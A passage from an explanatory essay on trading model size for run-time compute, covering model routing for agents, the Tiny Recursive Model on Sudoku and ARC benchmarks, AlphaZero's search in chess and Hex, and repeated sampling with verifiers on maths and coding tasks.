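Falling prices make the objection stronger. Suppose an agent processes a billion tokens a month. Replacing a large model that costs $10 per million tokens with a small one that costs $0.05 saves nearly $10,000 a month. If both prices fall tenfold, the saving is under $1,000, but the engineers who maintain the small models cost as much as before. Specialized models then make sense mainly for very heavy use, or where the data can't leave a device.

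Rare hard cases are the best-documented weakness. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) timed experts on 753 search and coding tasks and gave the same tasks to agents running Qwen3 models of different sizes. On tasks that took people up to six seconds, the 4-billion-parameter agent achieved 87% of the 32-billion-parameter agent's success rate in search and 92% in coding. On tasks that took people between 12.5 minutes and an hour, those figures fell to 25% and 17%. These were off-the-shelf models with no training for the particular tasks, so the result doesn't refute Belcak's proposal, but it does show how far a small model can fall behind a larger one when it is given a long, unfamiliar problem by mistake.

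### Sending each job to the right model

Success then depends on recognising the hard cases in advance. Alazraki and colleagues found that existing routers, which choose a model based on the task description, either did worse than the largest agent or failed to save much money. Their alternative is an auction in which every model submits a short plan. The system estimates the cost from the plan's length and the model's price, estimates the value partly by having the models rate each other's plans, and picks the plan with the lowest cost minus value. Models cheaper than the provisional winner can revise their plans using records of earlier auctions.

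This lowered total cost by 35% and cut the largest agent's work by 52%. Accuracy was slightly higher than when the largest agent worked alone. A plan probably reveals more than a task description because a short request can require a lot of work, and a model that hasn't understood the task tends to write a poor plan.

Other systems choose a model for each role or step. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a team of agents that operates Android phones. Its developers first used Gemini 3.1 Pro in every role, then replaced it with an 8-billion-parameter model in every role except the central decision-maker. The success rate changed by 0.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −6.1 to +7.2, so a loss of several points is possible. The cost per task fell only from $1.26 to $1.12 (11%), which suggests that the central role accounted for most of the cost.

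In *AgentRouter*, Paul and Nandy (2026) report a far larger saving from a 12-million-parameter classifier trained to choose among four tiers of model at every step. Costs were 72% lower, with 97.3% of the quality of using a frontier model throughout. The classifier chose correctly on 91% of the easiest steps but only 76 to 82% of the harder ones, where mistakes matter most. These figures come from their own benchmark, and the saving can be much smaller when one demanding role dominates, as in the Android result.

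In the Android system, an expensive large model still controlled the agent, so the small models made it cheaper to run but did not remove the need to train a large one. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a team of models that answers questions by searching and includes no large model. A 7-billion-parameter model checks the work and decides what happens next, while 3-billion-parameter models search and write the answers. This team performed almost as well as one with 7-billion-parameter models in every role, at 41.8% lower cost.

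## Can a tiny network trained from scratch reason?

Nearly all the small models in these agents began as language models trained on trillions of tokens of text. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) instead describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with about 7 million parameters that starts from random values and learns only from puzzles. TRM beat language models with hundreds of billions of parameters on several hard puzzle benchmarks. Whether that counts as reasoning depends on how well it handles puzzles it hasn't trained on, and the evidence that it can solve them is much stronger for Sudoku than for the ARC puzzles that made it famous.

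### How the Tiny Recursive Model works

A language model writes a Sudoku solution one token at a time, and one wrong digit ruins it. TRM fills in the whole grid at once and then revises it. It keeps track of the puzzle (x), its current answer (y) and a scratch state (z) for intermediate results. Each of these is a list of numbers, 512 for every cell. A single network with two layers, called "net" below, does all the updating:

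```
one round (x, y, z):
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x, y, z)      (update the scratch state)
        y = net(y, z)             (revise the answer)

training on one puzzle:
    set y and z to their starting values
    repeat up to 16 times:
        run one round
        read a digit for every cell from y
        estimate the chance that the whole grid is right
        compare both outputs with the truth to get the loss
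        adjust the parameters to lower the loss
        stop if the estimated chance is above one half
```

Each round runs the puzzle through the same two layers 21 times, which amounts to 42 layers of computation with the parameters of only two. Sixteen rounds amount to 672 layers.

The training program compares the answer with the correct grid after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever answer the previous round produced. The program passes y and z to the next round but never traces errors back through earlier rounds. Within a round, it traces errors only through the last of the three repetitions. This saves a lot of memory.

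A 4 × 4 Sudoku can illustrate two rounds. Every row, column and 2 × 2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4.

```
Puzzle        After round 1     After round 2
1 2 . 4       1 2 3 4           1 2 3 4
. 4 1 .       3 4 1 3           3 4 1 2
. 1 4 .       3 1 4 3           2 1 4 3
4 . . 1       4 3 3 1           4 3 2 1
```

In round 1, the clues determine three of the blank cells. The gap in row 1 must be 3 because the row already has 1, 2 and 4. The first cell of row 2 must be 3 because of its box, and the second cell of row 4 must be 3 because of its column. Each of the other four blanks could be 2 or 3. Suppose the network gives each digit a probability of about one half, slightly higher for 3. Its answer then has too many 3s, and each uncertain cell adds about 0.69 to the loss.

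In round 2, the network starts from that answer. Row 2 has two 3s, and the answer alone doesn't show which is wrong. The scratch state can record that the clues forced the first 3 but not the second, so the last cell of row 2 becomes 2. The first cell of row 3 and the third cell of row 4 change to 2 for similar reasons, and the grid is now correct.

Nobody programs these deductions, and one real round has enough passes to finish such a small puzzle. But experiments support keeping the answer and the scratch state separate. Accuracy on hard Sudokus was 87.4% with the two kept separate, 71.9% with a single state for both, and 77.6% with the scratch state split into several parts.

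### A simpler version of an earlier model

TRM is based on the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined a fast network for detailed computation with a slow one for planning, an arrangement they modelled on brain regions that work at different speeds. HRM also revises its answer over up to 16 supervised rounds.

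Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the comparison with the brain and treated the slow network's state as the current answer and the fast network's state as scratch work. One network can then do both jobs, because its inputs include the puzzle only when it updates the scratch work. The table shows how changing each design choice affected accuracy on hard Sudokus.

| Version | Parameters | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
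| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 |
| TRM, best version for Sudoku | 5 million | 87.4 |
| Two separate networks | 10 million | 82.4 |
| Four layers, with fewer scratch updates | 10 million | 79.5 |
| No averaging of parameters over time | 5 million | 79.9 |
| Errors traced through only the last two passes | 5 million | 56.5 |
| With self-attention | 7 million | 74.7 |

Tracing errors through more passes made the largest difference. HRM's training traced them through only the last two of six passes. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut with a theorem about networks whose state has stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM's state was probably still changing at that stage.

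The four-layer network may have done worse than the smaller one because there were only 1,000 original training puzzles, few enough for a large network to overfit. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects this but has no theory to support it. The larger network might do better with more data, so the result may only appear to contradict the scaling laws.

### Sudoku, mazes and ARC

Sudoku-Extreme contains 1,000 very hard puzzles for training and 423,000 for testing. Maze-Hard has 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing, each on a 30 × 30 grid with a shortest path of more than 110 steps. Every puzzle in a dataset follows the same rules.

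Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of the benchmark in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. In the format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a task typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as removing everything except the largest shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then receives a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the matching second grid with every cell correct.

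ARC tasks require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and counting, which children usually acquire by age four. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the benchmark and runs a yearly contest, keeps some tasks off the internet so developers can't train on them. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, includes only tasks that at least two members of the public solved.

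The table gives the percentages correct in *Less is More*. The ARC scores are for public tasks in the case of the small networks.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | undisclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 0.7 |
| o3-mini-high | undisclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | – | – | 37.0 | 4.9 |
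| Grok 4 | undisclosed | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| One-pass network | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

TRM's best Sudoku and maze scores come from different networks. The Sudoku version replaces attention, which calculates how much each cell should affect another for each puzzle, with learned connections that stay the same for every puzzle. This works well on Sudoku's 81 cells, but the same design solved none of the 900-cell mazes.

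The Sudoku result is good evidence of reasoning in a narrow sense. The network learned from 1,000 puzzles, each with 1,000 shuffled variants, and then solved most of a very large set of new ones. A network that answered in one pass solved none after training on the same original puzzles, so repeated revision was essential. The comparison with language models is less informative, because they weren't trained specifically on these puzzles. An ordinary Sudoku program can also solve all of them by search, without learning.

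Training took little compute. The ARC version took about three days on four H100 chips. At Epoch AI's suggested utilisation rate, that is about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

### Where does the ARC score come from?

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 when tested on tasks that were not public. HRM's developers had claimed 41% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize considered the drop somewhat large but said a model fitted too closely to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less.

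The researchers then changed parts of HRM one at a time. Replacing its two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points, so the brain-inspired design contributed little. Rounds of revision contributed much more. A second round raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training with many rounds. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when it was limited to one round during the test.

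Altered copies of the tasks also helped. HRM's developers swapped colours and rotated or flipped the grids to make up to 1,000 versions of each task, though about 300 gave nearly the same score and 30 came within 4% of the maximum. During the test, HRM solves many versions of a task, reverses the alterations in its answers and submits the most common ones.

HRM also trains on the example pairs from the test tasks, though not on the test answers, which the rules allow. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other training tasks and kept only the examples from the 400 test tasks, HRM still scored 31%. Its ability on these tasks therefore came mostly from fitting their own examples, and much less from general skills learned on other tasks.

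CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a new network with 76,000 parameters on each task alone, for about 20 minutes on a gaming chip. According to Chollet and colleagues, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Because CompressARC and HRM are different models, the gap between CompressARC's 20% and HRM's 31% is only a rough measure of how much HRM gains from training on many tasks together.

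When HRM and TRM solve a task, they receive the test grid but not the example pairs. They also receive an embedding, a learned list of numbers that identifies the task and the particular alteration. Training must therefore store the task's rule in the embedding and the network's parameters. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct embeddings with a blank one or random ones, and TRM's score on 400 public tasks fell from 40% to zero.

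The figure of 7 million parameters is also misleading for ARC because it leaves out the embeddings. Jolicoeur-Martineau used 960 tasks with up to 1,000 altered versions of each, and gave every version its own embedding of 512 numbers. Together these form a table of up to about 490 million learned numbers outside the main network. TRM uses only a small part of the table at a time, but the table stores much of the task-specific information. The Sudoku network doesn't have this problem because it uses the same embedding for every puzzle.

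Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that TRM scored 29.25% with one attempt at the original grid and 40% with voting over 1,000 altered versions. With voting, 38.25% of its answers were already correct after the first recursion step, and further steps at test time added only about 2 points. They tested one trained copy of TRM, which used four scratch updates instead of six.

### Reruns and rival small networks

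A practical solver needs to handle tasks that arrive after its main training. Ronan McGovern of the company Trelis tested whether a tiny recursive model (TRM) could do this in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). He trained a TRM for 48 hours on four H100s, until it scored about 10% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, then trained it for 12,500 more steps on new tasks within the contest's time limit. The adapted model scored 6.67% on the semi-private set.

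Adapting the model to a new task seemed to require changing both the embeddings and the main network, rather than only adding a new label. McGovern found a correct answer among 1,000 candidates for over 20% of ARC-AGI-2-level tasks, far more than the model solved with its two official attempts, so the network could sometimes produce the right grid but couldn't reliably select it.

Other small networks suggest that recursion isn't necessary for a good ARC score. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a plain transformer that was trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a gaming chip. It scored 44% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, about the same as TRM, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Like TRM, it trained on the test tasks' example pairs and learned an embedding for each task.

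Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a much higher score from a transformer with 75 million parameters. The model's input includes one of the task's example pairs, so it has direct evidence of the rule when it answers. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one H100. The same model scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and a group of eight scored 22%. These are the company's own results on public tasks, but they suggest that small networks continued to improve after TRM.

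Researchers have also built smaller networks, such as the 2-million-parameter model in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026). Its design treats colours or digits as interchangeable, whereas HRM and TRM have to learn that they are from altered copies of the training examples.

### Accuracy and cost

ARC Prize gave Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper its top research award in 2025, but larger systems won the prizes for the highest scores. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task. The team further trained a pretrained model on the examples in the test tasks and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles.

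By December 2026, four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the winner, competing as Fields Model, had reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winning programs are open source and run offline, so they can't call a commercial model such as GPT-6 during the test, but a team can still start from a downloaded model that somebody else pretrained. The result is therefore encouraging for cheap, open systems, but it doesn't show that training from scratch is enough.

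Large general models had reached similar scores a few months earlier. ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. TRM's 7.8% was higher than the scores of most large models in Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, but far below these.

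Cost doesn't rescue TRM on the harder tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists its ARC-AGI-2 run at $252, or $2.10 per task if the run covered 120 tasks. By late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro was both cheaper and more accurate:

| System | Tasks | Score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 32 | $1.48 |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44 | about $0.002 |
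| HRM | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 2 | $1.68 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI-2, public | 7.8 | about $2.10 |
| NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31 | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with repeated refinement | ARC-AGI-2 | 54 | $31 |

The system in the last row uses outside software to make Gemini check and revise its answers, which is a form of search at run time. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored much higher at a lower cost. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto calls its cost per task "negligible".

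HRM's cost figures include training, because it has to train on the test tasks before it can answer them. Gemini's price covers running a finished model, plus whatever share of development costs Google recovers from each customer. Users of HRM or TRM have to pay for more training whenever new tasks arrive.

Tiny networks have the clearest advantage when someone has a large batch of fairly easy puzzles and no large model available. Vakde's whole run on 400 tasks cost 67 cents, so that result did not need a very large training run.

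High scores don't prove that large models reason about every new task either. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour names for the numbers in the grid, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that Gemini had probably been trained on a lot of ARC data. They can't tell how much this raised its score, or whether Google intended it. Private test answers offer less protection when a model has been trained on many similar puzzles.

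### Puzzles without examples

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is:

(human actions / AI actions)^2

The score for a level can't exceed 100%. A system that needs 100 actions where the human reference player needs 10 gets 1%, even if it finishes the level. Percentages scored this way can't be compared with those from the earlier versions.

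Humans solved all the games in ARC-AGI-3, while every leading model scored below 1% at launch. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra with the standard test software, at a total cost of $26,000. Tufa Labs won the separate 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Faisal reports 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, but with a special test setup.

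Some of these gains may be specific to the format. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder. It did well when a puzzle used common mechanics but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Hand-written software can be even narrower. With software designed for one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1%, but zero on an unfamiliar game.

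TRM's training method doesn't carry over directly to such games, because it needs a correct answer grid after every round and an unfamiliar game provides none. The player has to discover the goal by acting. Jolicoeur-Martineau also notes that TRM can give only one fixed answer to each question, so it would need a different design for tasks with many good answers, such as writing an essay or a program.

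## How much training can search at run time replace?

TRM uses run-time compute to revise a single answer, while a search program uses it to compare many possible moves or answers before choosing one. Board games are the best place to measure how much training search can replace, because their rules determine exactly what each move leads to and who has won.

### How AlphaZero searches

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learns chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, entirely by playing against itself. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, its neural network takes a board position and returns two estimates. The value estimates how the game will end, and the policy gives each legal move a probability of being the right one. Before every move, the program uses these estimates to explore a tree of possible continuations:

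1. From the current position, it follows the most promising move for whichever side is to play, and repeats this until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
2. The network evaluates that position.
3. The program adds the new value to the running average of every move that led there.
4. After a fixed number of repetitions, it plays the move it has examined most often.

The most promising move is the one with the highest score:

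score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the policy, n is how many times the program has examined it, N is the sum of n over all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has examined move A nine times and move B once. If A has Q = 0.50 and P = 0.6, and B has Q = 0.45 and P = 0.3, then A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.92. The program examines B next because it has hardly examined it so far, even though B's average is lower. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the search concentrates on moves that have turned out well.

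AlphaZero's network plays better with search than without it, so the games it plays with search make good training data. Training on them improves the network, which improves the next round of searches. Much of the compute in an AlphaZero training run goes into these searches.

### An exchange rate for Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training, and played the snapshots against each other. The longest runs took only about 10^17 FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for LeWorldModel.

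The results are in Elo ratings, which predict scores from the difference between two players. A player rated d points higher than an opponent can expect this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute raised a network's rating by about 500 points. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of games.

Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. To play equally well, a player with a tenth of the training compute needs about 15 times as much search on every move, and one with a hundredth needs about 225 times as much. Search can replace training only up to a point, because each network's rating levelled off as its search grew.

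The exchange saves compute only if the program won't play much. Let T be the training compute and U the run-time compute over the program's whole life, both before the exchange. Cutting the training tenfold saves 0.9T and searching 15 times as much adds 14U, so U must be below about 6% of T. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, and suggested that it can because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

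Hex is a simple game, and nobody has shown that the same rate holds elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) points out that small networks need less compute to run, which is a practical reason to prefer them when a player has limited time for each move. But it estimates that AlphaZero's networks may have been up to 100 times too small for their training compute, if trends from simpler games carry over to chess and Go.

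### Chess with and without search

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, relies on very deep search. It assumes that both sides play their best moves and skips continuations that can't affect its choice. Its network is built for speed and updates its evaluation after each move instead of recalculating it from scratch, so Stockfish can examine hundreds of millions of positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's computer-chess rating in April 2026 as 3652, compared with 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on AlphaZero.

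*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2024) describes the opposite design, a network with 270 million parameters that plays chess without search. The chess engine Stockfish 16 judged every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move, which produced 15.3 billion judgements. The network learned to predict these judgements, and it plays the move it predicts Stockfish would rate highest. By the usual formula, training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Stockfish's judgements took another 24 years of computing time, spread over many machines.

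The table shows ratings from a tournament between the programs. AlphaZero and Leela examined 400 positions per move when they searched, and used only their value estimates when they didn't.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (27.6 million parameters) | 1992 | 2470 |
| DeepMind's transformer (270 million parameters) | 2299 | – |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
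| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

AlphaZero's network is a tenth the size of the transformer. It was 307 points weaker than the transformer without search, but 171 points stronger with search. With search, AlphaZero uses about as much compute per move as the transformer. The transformer processes 79 tokens for each of around 30 legal moves, which takes about 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP. AlphaZero's network applies most of its parameters at each of the board's 64 squares, so its 400 evaluations take about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP. Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from comparisons like this, because the programs were trained in different ways. AlphaZero's advantage may come partly from self-play.

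The transformer reached grandmaster level against people on the website Lichess, with a rating of 2895. This doesn't show that training needs no search, because the transformer learned from the results of billions of short searches by Stockfish. It also rated 412 points below Stockfish in the tournament, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it. Without search, the transformer had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans without making progress, so the researchers had Stockfish choose the move in those positions.

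Deep search can't always make up for a poor evaluation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, using a network with 190 million parameters, set up a defence that Stockfish couldn't break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its own side as almost certain to win, but the game ended in a draw.

### Many attempts at one question

Language models usually answer questions that, unlike games, have no fixed rules for determining which answer is right. A system that searches for an answer must therefore both generate a right one and recognise it.

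Repeated sampling deals with the first problem. A language model normally chooses each token with some randomness, so its answers differ from one attempt to the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, at least one of 50 attempts will be right about 92% of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the model lacks a method the problem requires, its success rate may be close to zero, and 50 attempts will hardly help.

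The simplest way to choose among the attempts is to take the most common answer. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model scored 80% on school arithmetic problems when the most common of its four answers was used. That was within 4 points of GPT-4o-mini, an older commercial model, at 43% lower cost. This method fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it finds the right answer.

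A verifier, a program or model that checks answers, can pick out a right answer even when right answers are rare, but it has to be very reliable. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 50 right answers and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 51% of the time. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

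To raise that figure to 95%, the verifier would have to accept fewer than 0.3% of wrong answers. A model that succeeds half the time would reach 95% with the original verifier. Weak models therefore need much better verifiers than strong models to reach the same accuracy. Formal proof checkers, such as the engine in DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, are reliable enough. Thorough tests can also be reliable enough for some programs, but few verifiers exist for advice or essays.

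A verifier can also guide the search before an answer is finished. In beam search, the language model writes several first steps, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best few. The model then writes several next steps for each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. To train the verifier, developers can have the model finish a solution many times from a given step and record how often it gets the right answer. The verifier's score then plays the same role in the search as AlphaZero's value estimate.

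### Early tests against larger models

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on 500 school competition problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. With few attempts, beam search did better than choosing among complete answers, but this advantage shrank and often reversed as the number of attempts grew towards 256. A method that looked several steps ahead before judging each step, and so came closest to AlphaZero's search, generally did worst for the same compute.

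More beam search lowered accuracy on easy problems, probably because of flaws in the verifier. A more powerful search is better at finding solutions the verifier scores highly, including ones it scores highly by mistake. Some solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. More beam search helped on moderately hard problems, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

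The researchers then compared the model with one about 14 times larger that answered once, giving both the same total compute for training and use. Let M be the ratio of the two sizes, and R the number of tokens the model will generate in service for each token of training text. The smaller model can then use k times its normal run-time compute:

k = M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

When the larger model has 14 times as many parameters as the small one (M = 14) and 0.16 tokens are generated in use for every training token (R = 0.16), the small model can use 258 times its usual compute per answer (k = 258) for the same total compute as the larger model. That multiple falls to 63 when R is 0.79 and to 16 when R is 22, because the compute saved on training is spread over more answers. Extra run-time compute generally beat the larger model on easy and medium problems when R was below 1. The larger model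 was usually better on hard problems or under heavy use.

The comparison behind these results somewhat favours search. Snell and colleagues used 2,048 attempts per problem to estimate its difficulty and choose the best method for each level, but didn't count that compute. They also compared against a larger model trained on the same amount of text, whereas the Chinchilla work suggests that a developer with 14 times the compute should increase both the model's size and the amount of text.

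Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested a much larger difference in size. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 26.0% on MATH-500 when it answered once. With 512 attempts and a verifier, it scored 72.2%, compared with 71.4% for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model answering once, a lead of four problems out of 500. On the harder AIME problems, the small model solved three (10.0%) and the large one seven (23.3%). A 3-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter model on both tests.

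The title's comparison leaves out the verifier. The study's verifiers had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, so whichever one checked the 1-billion-parameter model was larger than it. The choice of verifier also mattered a lot. With some verifiers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than it would have with a simple vote.

Liu and colleagues also report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 83.3% on the AIME math problems when it used search, compared with 79.8% for R1. They estimate that R1's pretraining took about 79 times as much compute as the smaller model's, but they count all of R1's parameters for every token. Counting only the 37 billion that R1 uses for each token reduces the ratio to about 4. The smaller model's score also depended on what it learned from R1.

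On hard problems, search was a poor substitute for training on R1's outputs. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using search with a 72-billion-parameter verifier, scored 91.0% on MATH-500, close to the 92.4% scored by a model distilled from R1 that answered once. On the harder AIME problems, the ordinary model with search scored 36.7%, compared with 63.3% for the distilled model.

### Measurements from 2026

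Repeated sampling suits programming because a system can test programs by running them. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model eight attempts at each task and used tests to choose one. They compared this model with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family that had one attempt.

| Benchmark | 7B, eight attempts (%) | 32B, one attempt (%) | Speed advantage of the 7B model |
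|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8 | 77.9 | 2.0x |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4 | 85.1 | 2.2x |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5 | 27.1 | 5.9x |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7 | 56.6 | 1.3x |

Although eight attempts by the small model need about 1.75 times as many operations as one by the large model, if all attempts are equally long, the small model was faster. A chip generating text for one user spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, so it can apply the same parameters to eight attempts at once with little added delay. On MBPP+, eight attempts took the small model only 1.73 times as long as one. Running attempts together is useful on a personal computer, which would otherwise have idle capacity, but a busy data center already uses its spare capacity for other users' requests.

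Many users could expect worse results than these, because they would not have the benchmark's tests. For BigCodeBench, the researchers used some of those tests to choose a program and kept the rest for grading. A compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.9% after 50 attempts when it could use the benchmark's tests, but 53.5% when it had to write its own. Its own tests often gave correct and incorrect programs the same results. On LiveCodeBench, there was often no correct program to choose, because even 500 attempts produced none for 57% of the tasks.

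Those models date from 2024 and don't reason at length before answering. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five newer, low-priced reasoning models against Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each task once. The table shows the number of tasks solved and the average cost per task for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five.

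| Tasks | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra compute | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 competition maths problems | 46 ($0.051) | 52 ($0.176) | 57 ($0.103) |
| 100 programming problems | 99 ($0.013) | 99 ($0.027) | 93 ($0.028) |
| 160 tasks in everyday apps | 78 ($0.020) | 82 ($0.020) | 148 ($0.097) |
| 30 command-line tasks | 3 ($0.307) | 3 ($0.363) | 13 ($1.930) |

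In mathematics, the extra attempts closed about half the gap between Flash and Opus but made Flash the more expensive of the two. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, the same result costs $0.088, slightly less than Opus. In programming, Flash scored higher than Opus without extra attempts. Opus scored lower because a software library was missing, and its score rose to 99 once the researchers supplied the library.

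The programming results also show how much a good check helps. Each of the five models wrote three programs for every problem, and 457 of the 500 sets of three contained a correct program. Choosing among them by running them on the problem's public examples gave 453 correct submissions. When the model that wrote the programs chose instead, only 376 submissions were correct, mostly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437.

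Extra compute helped agents least. An agent that sends a wrong message or deletes a file can't simply discard the attempt, so the researchers had the models compare plans before acting, or review their work after every two steps. The reviews reduced Flash's score on app tasks from 78 to 55. Some of the other models often failed to produce a usable plan, so these results don't show whether comparing plans would help a system that could produce them reliably.

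Not all of the cheap models that Yang and colleagues tested were small: two of them have about 80 billion and 120 billion parameters.

### How often will people use it?

Even with a reliable check and a small model that sometimes succeeds, search saves compute overall only if the system isn't used too much. Suppose a developer could train either a small model with N_S parameters or a large one with N_L, on the same D tokens of text. If the small model needs k attempts to match one by the large model, it loses its advantage in total compute once the large model would have generated this many tokens in service:

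3 × D × (N_L − N_S) / (k × N_S − N_L)

For models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and eight attempts, this is about 3.1 × D. If the training text had 5 trillion tokens, the small model would use less compute in total until users had received about 16 trillion tokens of answers. Most companies need far fewer, but a popular chatbot could exceed that number. If the small model needed 100 attempts, the limit would fall to about 0.6 trillion. With four attempts or fewer, the small model always uses less compute. The formula leaves out the verifier, which can use as much compute as the model it checks.

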